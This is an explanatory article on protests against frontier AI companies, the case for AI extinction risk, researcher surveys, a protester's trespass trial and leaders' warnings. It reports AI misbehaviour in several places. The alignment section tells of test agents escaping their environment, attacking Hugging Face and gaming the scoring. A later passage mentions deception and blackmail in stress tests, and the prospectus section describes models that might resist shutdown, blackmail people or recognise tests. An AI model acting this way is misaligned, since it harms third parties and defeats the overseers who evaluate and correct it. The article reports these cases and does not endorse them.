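# Protests against frontier AI companies, and the charge that their leaders build what they warn about

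## What are the companies building, and why is it called dangerous?

Frontier AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. Since 2023 people have protested outside their offices, mainly charging that the companies' leaders say AI could kill everyone but keep building it. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people stood outside its San Francisco headquarters, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Africanews' *US* (2026) reported that some carried signs reading "Ban RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares, acknowledged that it would not be safe to let AI systems design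 their next generations without supervision.

### How a model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. These numbers are set by training, and nobody writes them by hand. The network first guesses the next piece of text repeatedly across an enormous body of writing. After each round of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right guesses more likely. Later, the company has the model attempt tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced a high score. To get a more capable model, a company mostly repeats this process with more computing power, better data and harder tasks, then tests the result to find out what it can do.

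Engineers therefore choose the data, the scoring and the size of the network, but not the reasoning it ends up using, and they can read only fragments of that reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares emphasize this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* outlines their argument that such networks are "grown" and that engineers cannot inspect the plan inside.

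Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. It is hard partly because a system's score is only a proxy for what people want it to do. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skill of a large number of agents (models that take many actions in a row on a computer). The agents got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two safety research organisations, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. This was a failure of alignment because the agents pursued marks when OpenAI wanted to measure their skill. It had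 real victims, though it was far from an attempt to seize power.

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He added that the machine would have to stay controllable. Parts of this process exist today. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, proposes and tests changes to itself, including some that make it better at making further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) acknowledges this but points out that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. IBTimes UK noted that METR has found AI already speeds up Anthropic's research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident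 that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, as reported in Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. The companies have AI that helps people build AI, but they can only forecast whether its contribution will compound without people doing the work.

In late 2026, companies and consumers trust AI agents to answer email, edit documents and make sales calls, though the agents still make mistakes. AI has also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and helped scientists design new viruses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Shantanu Jain, who works at OpenAI and so is not a neutral judge, spoke of "superhuman feats of software engineering" in Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*.

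### The argument for extinction risk

Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI kills all of humanity. "Existential risk" is a wider term, which also covers a permanent loss of human control over the future. The usual argument for both runs roughly like this:

1. Companies will build AI systems that are more capable than people at the things that bring power, such as science, hacking, persuasion and planning.
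2. Nobody will be able to verify what those systems aim at, because training rewards behaviour and leaves the aims behind it out of sight.
3. People will hand over control anyway, since a company or an army that keeps a human in every decision will fall behind one that does not.
4. Some of these systems will have aims that conflict with human interests, and a capable system with such aims does better if people can neither correct it nor switch it off.
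5. There is no second try. Once systems stronger than people act against them, people cannot go back, repair the training and start again.

Some evidence supports the early steps. On verifying aims, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that researchers do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and are not clearly on track to find one. Financial Express also reports his view that current models pose a low risk, so the worry is about future models.

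People are already handing some control to AI. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war. The pressure behind this is competition. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that capabilities might run ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

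The evidence that a system might work against its makers comes from experiments. Models have behaved deceptively in Anthropic's stress tests and have resorted to blackmail in simulated environments. Researchers set up those situations to find out what a model would do when given an objective and an opportunity to misbehave. The results show that trained models can behave this way, but they are limited evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use, and weaker evidence of whether a future model would do it persistently.

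The last step combines two different outcomes, loss of control and extinction, and nobody can observe it in advance. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out how much more extinction would require. A catastrophe that killed billions would still fall short of it if some people survived. Human populations live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so civilisation could collapse without the species dying out.

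Those who fear extinction reply that a disease could kill people without civilisation collapsing first. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, lists engineered viruses among the ways a hostile system could kill people. Such a system could also search for survivors, unlike an earthquake or a famine. But this reply assumes a system that aims to eliminate people or is indifferent to mass death, so it depends on all the earlier steps in the argument.

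### Where doubters get off

Doubters reject different steps of the argument. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected their objections in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), though he thinks the danger is real and has little patience with those who deny it. Some hold that superintelligence or self-improvement is impossible. Others accept that very capable machines are possible but deny that they would try to preserve themselves unless programmed to, or expect that people could always turn them off. Still others think superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic. The step from lost control to everyone's death looks the weakest of the five, because it has the least evidence and the most to prove. Without that step, the risk of permanent disempowerment remains.

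Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objects to the whole chain. In a remark that Yampolskiy quotes, he says that doomsday scenarios rest on "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster. His objection is partly arithmetic, because a series of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 60% each, it is about 8%.

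That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of doom, but it does much less to show that the danger is negligible. Someone who gives each step a probability of only about 63% still gets a 10% chance of disaster. Shermer's point also applies in full only if there is a single route to it. Yampolskiy argues that there are very many, including people building a dangerous system on purpose. If he is right, a failed step rules out one route but not the others. How much the other routes add to the risk depends on how independent they are. Most need systems far more capable than today's, so a doubter who is right that this first step will fail can rule out most of them.

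### What researchers think the odds are

The largest recent attempt to quantify this comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the group analysed answers from 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake.

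For the main question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These estimates include outcomes in which humanity survives but is permanently disempowered, so they are not the odds that everyone dies.

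*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 round. The median doubled to 10% while the mean barely moved. The doubling probably overstates the change in opinion. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can jump this much when a fairly small group in the middle changes its mind.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and complained that such questions promote the idea they are supposed to measure. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it assigns differently worded questions at random and that in 2023 all three versions produced a median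 of 5% or 10%. The result therefore holds across different wordings, but this does not fully answer Dietterich's objection, because every version still raises the possibility of extinction. In another study, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Portfolio notes that the two findings are compatible, since a person can think a disaster has a one in ten chance and still worry more, day to day, about something else.

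The survey respondents' answers about timing also varied widely with the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave even odds by 2042. When it asked about the automation of every occupation, which sounds similar, they gave even odds by 2098, 56 years later. This is another reason to treat their extinction estimates as rough, since researchers this sensitive to phrasing are unlikely to have precise probabilities in mind.

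Other groups give different estimates, partly because they were answering different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of people dying within five years. Its median expert puts the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI advances rapidly by 2030. Hubinger personally puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a figure of about 50% in a series of interviews. The interviewers found their subjects through personal contacts and admit that members of safety teams are over-represented. Such selection matters a great deal. At a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5% before anyone had spoken.

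A smaller and newer poll points to disagreement about the first step, building AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 52.4% of them think this still needs a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. With so few respondents, these figures are weak evidence at most.

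Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it, which seems right. The surveys show that a large share of the researchers who answer them do not regard the danger as negligible, but they cannot establish how large it is. Nor do they settle what to do about it. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Respondents agreed much more about safety research, with 72% in favour of more.

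The protesters and the companies have to argue while nobody knows how large the danger is, and their dispute comes down to three questions. Is it fair to accuse company leaders of building what they warn about? Are the leaders' defences sound, starting with the claim that someone else would build it anyway? And is safety work (research, testing or policy work meant to reduce the chance of serious harm from AI) worth doing despite the uncertainty?

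## Who protests outside AI companies, and what do they want?

The protests grew out of an open letter. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Elon Musk also signed, and he founded the AI company xAI the same year.

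The signatories' worries ranged from AI-generated propaganda and the automation of jobs to a loss of control over society. Besides the pause, they wanted independent audits before companies trained new systems, and tracking of large pools of computing power. The institute suggested judging a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it. This measure is crude, but regulators can apply it before a model is built, which they can't do with tests of the model's abilities.

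Some critics thought the letter asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that alignment might take decades to solve and that the halt should be indefinite. Timnit Gebru, who studies the social harms of AI, and others objected that the letter promoted a science-fiction scenario and distracted from problems AI was already causing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Critics also objected that nobody could enforce a pause. No pause followed, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in 2025.

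### The first rallies

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job as a chief executive on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He had become worried after reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Five people came to the group's first protest, held that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

In November 2023 PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park in England, where governments were holding the first AI Safety Summit. The governments signed a declaration that acknowledged potential catastrophic risks. Meindertsma saw this as a small first step and wanted binding treaties.

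In February 2024, PauseAI protested at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco over both extinction risk and OpenAI's recent change to a usage policy that had prohibited military uses of its models. On 13 May 2024, shortly before the AI summit in Seoul, people protested in thirteen countries, including the United States, Britain, Brazil and Germany. One sign in San Francisco read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience".

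### Blockades, hunger strikes and a disappearance

Other activists wanted stronger tactics than rallies and more than a pause. In 2024 some of them formed Stop AI, based in Oakland. Its members have blocked the doors of AI companies and accepted arrest for doing so. Matthew Hall, then its interim leader, described Stop AI as a nonviolent group that seeks a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence (Levy, 2025, *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*).

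In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to AI development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, saying his body was beginning to shut down, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

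Michaël Trazzi held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London the same month. He made a narrower demand, asking Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to commit to a halt if the other major companies agreed to one. Hassabis could have made that promise without giving up anything until his competitors did too, whereas Reichstadter was asking Amodei to act against his own company's business.

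Stop AI's claim to be nonviolent came into doubt a few weeks later. One of its leaders said that Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old co-founder, punched him in late 2025 during a disagreement about the organisation. The group expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared within days. Its members feared he might attack OpenAI, so they alerted the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Gazetteer SF reported that the San Francisco Police Department had warned that he was potentially violent.

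No attack on the offices followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. At a press conference before her own trial in 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn, one of Stop AI's lead organisers, pleaded with him over the livestream to get in touch. She said the group was worried about him and that everyone could learn from past mistakes.

The case shows that Stop AI feared violence from one of its founders, but not that he planned any. To its credit, the group expelled him and warned the people it thought he might hurt, though doing so brought it the worst publicity of its short history. Reichstadter told Levy that he would do whatever it takes, so long as it is nonviolent, because his children's lives and future are at stake.

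### Marches in 2026

The protests became more frequent in 2026. Protesters marched in London in February and in San Francisco on 21 March, 11 July, 17 September and 14 November, and a walkout took place on 20 October. Crowd figures are imprecise, ranging from "over 200" to "about 400" for 11 July and from "two dozen" to "dozens" for 17 September. Honest counts can differ because people join and leave during a march, and "over 200" is only a minimum. Even 400 people would be a small march for San Francisco, though that is eighty times the turnout in Brussels three years earlier.

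The best-documented protest took place outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that over 100 people attended and that there was another protest in New York the same day. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, joined the San Francisco protest, and David Krueger of Evitable gave a speech.

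Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, reported two rallies outside the building that day. Members of Stop AI sat down at the doors, and police arrested four people at the request of the building's owner. By then most of the crowd had gone home. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, saw the protesters in handcuffs by 2:30 p.m. and heard the remaining crowd chant "Stop AI!" as officers dragged one of them away. A police lieutenant told Pho that Reichstadter was among the four and that they would each be released with a ticket and a court date.

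Most of the protesters wanted the company and the press to hear them, and a handful had come prepared to break the law. Describing the day as a rally of a hundred people that ended in arrests is therefore accurate but a little misleading.

### What the groups ask for

The groups agree that companies should not be free to continue as they are, but they differ over what should stop, who should stop it and for how long.

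| Group or campaign | Demand | Who would have to act | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause: each company promises to stop if every other major developer credibly does the same | Company leaders | As long as the others also hold back |
| PauseAI | Pause on training the most powerful general systems, backed by a treaty | Governments | Until developers know how to build such systems safely and under democratic control |
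| Stop AI | Ban | Governments, worldwide | Permanently |
| Ban RSI | Ban on recursive self-improvement | AI companies, and governments if the ban is to be law | No stated end |
| Irreplaceable | Freeze | Companies, until Congress acts | Until Congress legislates |

PauseAI has the most detailed plan. It wants an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Companies could train a general AI system only if its safety could be guaranteed, and could release it only if it had no dangerous capabilities. Meindertsma cites as precedents the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the protocol that bans blinding laser weapons.

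The bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and blinding lasers show that states can agree to give up a technology. But industry found substitutes for the chemicals, and few armies depended on the lasers. Advanced AI has no obvious substitute, and companies and governments expect to gain a great deal from it. PauseAI also requires that safety be guaranteed. Nobody can guarantee that for a frontier model today, so the pause could last a long time, even though PauseAI calls it temporary.

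Stop AI would not lift its ban even then. The scope of that ban is less clear. Hall spoke of superintelligence. At the start of Kaufmyn's trial, the group also called for an end to work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks). After her sentencing, Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* described the aim as a permanent, international ban on the development of AI. Taken literally, that would end even research on medical imaging and spam filters, whereas a ban on superintelligence would leave today's products alone.

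The ban on recursive self-improvement seems the most modest demand, because people could still build more capable models themselves, though how much it would restrict companies depends on the definition. KQED describes recursive self-improvement as AI autonomously designing and building its successor, which no company says it has achieved. Pho describes it as a process in which AI systems "design, train, or refine themselves". Companies already use models to write training code and grade other models' answers, so a ban based on Pho's definition could restrict a good deal of their everyday work. A workable rule would need to specify how much of the work a person must do and how an inspector would check.

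Anthropic's position gives the demand some support. The company says on its website that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are ready for it. If it is not inevitable, a company can choose not to pursue it. Anthropic could answer that its restraint would achieve little if others carried on.

Irreplaceable would keep its freeze in place until Congress legislates. This has democratic appeal because elected representatives would set the terms on which development resumed. However, even a weak law would end the freeze. The freeze would also bind nobody outside the United States.

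Kaufmyn said after her sentencing that Stop AI was shifting its attention from company executives to City Hall, because legislators "need to stop those companies". San Francisco's supervisors cannot impose an international ban, but they are easier to reach than Amodei, who ignored a man's month-long hunger strike outside his office.

### Jobs, data centres and war

Many people at these protests worry about more than extinction. KQED reported that some protesters on 19 November were worried about an AI bubble, meaning investment far beyond what the technology will earn. In an interview with Democracy Now!, Kaufmyn talked about military targeting systems, surveillance, lost jobs and suicides before saying that the chief executives know they are putting all of humanity at risk.

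This broadens the coalition, but its members do not all need the same thing. A perfectly aligned AI system could still put people out of work. A conditional pause would leave existing models in use, including those that armies and police forces already have. A ban on recursive self-improvement would not stop anyone from building a data centre next to a village. Of the demands in the table, only the broadest version of Stop AI's ban would address every complaint, and it is also the least likely to become law.

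Local grievances may draw more support than warnings of extinction. Gazetteer SF noted that Stop AI has struggled to gain support in San Francisco while public anger over data centres has grown. About 20 people, most of them members, attended the group's press conference on the first day of Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Perhaps this is because people can see a data centre going up and hear its cooling fans, while extinction risk depends on an argument about machines that do not exist yet.

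Concern about extinction and concern about present harms seem to coexist easily enough inside the protests, though Gebru's objection to the 2023 letter implies that the first draws attention away from the second. Opposition to military AI helped bring people to protest outside OpenAI in 2024, and Kaufmyn treats the harms she sees today as evidence that the companies cannot be trusted with something more dangerous.

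### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn is a retired teacher from Berkeley who taught at the City College of San Francisco and organised for its union. She had previously spent short periods in jail over protests against nuclear weapons and war. On 22 February 2025, she and other members of Stop AI went to OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street.

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* gives the prosecution's account. The protesters put a chain and a large padlock on the front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911. Officers told the protesters they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chain.

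Reichstadter was also one of three defendants charged over a blockade of OpenAI. After a hearing on 21 November 2025, the court postponed his trial to 5 December. Levy dates that blockade to 2024, a year before the one for which Kaufmyn stood trial. Police had been arresting members of the group since 2024, but she was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco.

Before that, the defence tried to make Altman testify. In November 2025, someone from the Public Defender's Office served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event in San Francisco. The court quashed it in December, so he did not have to testify. Kaufmyn said her lawyers hoped to reissue it.

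In June 2026 a jury convicted her on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said in a statement that the verdict was a message that protesters may not "endanger public safety as a means to an end" (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026).

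Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the count of interfering with a business. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF that he did so because of First Amendment free-speech issues. Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail but would serve seven, because each day served counted as two. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service. Mishaan said they would challenge the stay-away order.

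This was a light sentence, given that Kaufmyn had faced up to a year. She began serving it on 14 August. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reported that her supporters called it the first imprisonment over a protest against AI, and that Krueger said she might go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". The comparison flatters the protest in one respect that matters in court, because Parks broke the rule she objected to, segregation on buses, whereas Kaufmyn does not object to the law against trespass.

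### Could the danger excuse the blockade?

Kaufmyn pleaded not guilty and relied on the defence of necessity, which excuses an illegal act if the defendant committed it to prevent something worse. Under California's standard jury instructions, she had to prove each of the following points, though only as more likely true than not:

1. She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
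2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed this too in the same circumstances.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

A jury can consider this argument only if the judge first decides there is enough evidence for it. When the trial opened, Kaufmyn did not know whether she would be allowed to use it. It seems that she was, because Russell testified for her and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reported that the jury rejected her argument that her actions were necessary. Krueger gave the same account.

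She could easily meet two of the six points. Nobody could blame her for the state of AI, and her readiness to go to jail is good evidence that she believed what she said. On the third, a chained door can be dangerous in a fire, but if the jury accepted that the danger she described was real, the fire risk was small by comparison.

The companies' warnings bear mainly on the fifth point, whether her belief was reasonable. Kaufmyn cited Altman's remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". A juror who might dismiss an activist's fears has more reason to take them seriously when the head of the company she was protesting against has voiced them too. Courts normally restrict hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert. But the defence can offer Altman's words without proving them true, to show what Kaufmyn had heard and why she came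 to believe it. Testimony from Altman could have gone further, because her lawyer could have asked him whether the danger was real and how near it was.

Even so, his warnings would not have resolved the first two points, which look like the weakest parts of her case. As for the emergency, OpenAI had no system in February 2025 that could have killed everyone, and a warning about what future AI might do is not evidence of danger that weekend. The protesters' best reply is that people would get no second try with a system stronger than they are, so the time to act is before the danger is visible. That is a serious argument for regulation, but as a rule for necessity it would excuse law-breaking over any distant danger that someone sincerely thought irreversible.

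The officers had also offered her a legal alternative, a few feet away. She could answer that people had already tried letters and rallies and the companies had carried on, but courts have tended not to accept this argument. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a case about people who had disrupted a tax office to protest against American policy in El Salvador, a federal appeals court held that necessity can never excuse breaking a law that is not itself the target of the protest, partly because Congress can always change a policy, so a lawful route always exists. The decision does not bind California's state courts, but its reasoning closely fits a trespass at OpenAI. The appeals court also doubted that such protests can prevent the harm they oppose, and it would have been hard to argue that padlocking one entrance on a Saturday could help prevent extinction.

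Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show which point failed, and it is not a finding that AI is safe. The jurors could have believed everything Russell told them about the danger and still have convicted her, because she could have protested from the pavement. Kaufmyn said that, given Russell's testimony, the verdict made her "disappointed in humans".

OpenAI has attacked Russell's credibility in a different case, the lawsuit that Musk brought against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* describes a motion in which the company asked the court to exclude his testimony and called his views "speculative" and "alarmist". The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of a double standard, because Altman had signed a warning about extinction. OpenAI's position is awkward but less contradictory than it sounds, because a company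 can believe that a danger deserves attention and still argue that an expert's predictions about it should be excluded from a lawsuit over its corporate structure.

If the four people arrested on 19 November go to trial, they will be able to cite a newer document, Anthropic's prospectus. In it, Pho reported, Anthropic told investors that if safeguards fell short, AI acting without human direction could bring "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is in one way stronger evidence than Altman's remark, because a company is legally answerable to investors for what it puts in a prospectus. But lawyers have reason to list every conceivable risk, since investors may sue over one the company left out. The warning shows that Anthropic thinks the danger real enough to disclose, but it is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks the danger is.

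## What have company leaders said about the danger, and what have they done?

The heads of AI companies were warning about extinction long before any of their companies prepared to go public. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He wrote that the machine would probably have some other goal and not care much about people either way, rather than be evil. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology. That December he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit.

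OpenAI has since released increasingly capable models, from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-5 in 2025. In March 2025 it closed a $40 billion funding round at a valuation of $300 billion, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. OpenAI made its best-known safety promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team never got the computing power.

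Altman's tone has also changed. In a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that the transition so far felt less strange than he had expected. He still wanted the alignment problem solved before superintelligence became cheap and widespread. Protesters who quote his 2015 post do so accurately, but he wrote it more than a decade ago, before he ran an AI company.

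### The 2023 statement and the leaders' odds

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of three AI companies: Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did not sign.

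The sentence contains no probability, no date and no demand that anyone stop. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50%. The three men's signatures are therefore good evidence that they regarded extinction as a serious possibility, but no evidence that they thought it likely.

On a podcast in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Both figures cover outcomes other than extinction. The first explicitly included people, organisations and countries misusing AI or fighting over it, as well as models going wrong by themselves.

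He has since objected to how people use such numbers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, compares the common view to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. He thinks the odds depend on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders cannot check that promise unless he says what evidence would change his mind. His earlier figures are still informative because they are his estimate of how things will go given the choices he expects people to make, and he evidently did not expect all of them to be good.

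Hassabis told the Guardian in October 2023 that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He has never put a number on the chance of catastrophe, but told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that it was "definitely non-zero". In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the decision, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. The next month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and took about three weeks to publish any safety document for it, although it had promised governments at the 2024 Seoul summit to be open about safety. Google said the March version was experimental, but it was available to the public.

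Musk's actions have differed the most from his words. In 2014 he compared work on AI to "summoning the demon." At a conference in March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%, but said he thought the good scenario outweighed the bad one. By then he had signed the 2023 pause letter and founded xAI. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. At the launch Musk said he thought the technology would turn out well, but that even if it didn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

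Musk, who sees at least a one in ten chance that AI ends humanity, now supplies computing power to a rival AI company as well as his own. SpaceX, which he runs, owns xAI and rents computing power to Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

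### Leaders who play the danger down

Zuckerberg, by contrast, has never said he believes AI could end the world. In 2017 he called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible" and said he was optimistic. When he announced in July 2025 that Meta would build what he called personal superintelligence, he acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and said the company would have to be careful about which models it gave away, but he did not suggest that the project might kill anyone. People can accuse him of being wrong or careless, but not of building something he believes could end the world.

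Jensen Huang leads Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier AI companies train on. He has called the companies' fears a "distraction" and said that if they cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors*. Nvidia would lose a great deal of money if its customers slowed down, though that does not make his view wrong. President Trump has gone further and called the warnings "a hoax".

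### Anthropic's prospectus

Most of these statements carry little legal risk for the speaker, since nobody can sue a chief executive over a guess on a podcast, but a company can be sued over its prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator. Newspapers saw a version in September, the company filed publicly on 26 October, and it amended the filing in November before its shares began trading. Press quotations can therefore come from different versions.

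Every version of Anthropic's prospectus contained an unusual amount about risk. In the September draft, the risk section took up about 80 of 261 pages, while the description of the business took up 48, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. By October, the risk section had grown to 93 of 335 pages. SpaceX's prospectus this year devoted about 38 of its 277 pages to risk.

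Beyond the general warning of "catastrophic or existential risks", Anthropic told investors that its models might "resist shutdown" or try to blackmail people into keeping them running. It also wrote that models' ability to notice when they are being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its makers learn little about how it will behave afterwards. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also described its decisions about which models are safe to release as judgement calls and said it could not guarantee getting them right.

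Anthropic warned that recursive self-improvement, in which a model helps build its successor, could pass on the model's flaws, which would be "difficult to detect or remediate". It also warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. CBS News reported both warnings in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, where David Hsu of the Wharton School complained that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the technology's capabilities could outpace safety.

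### What a risk factor is

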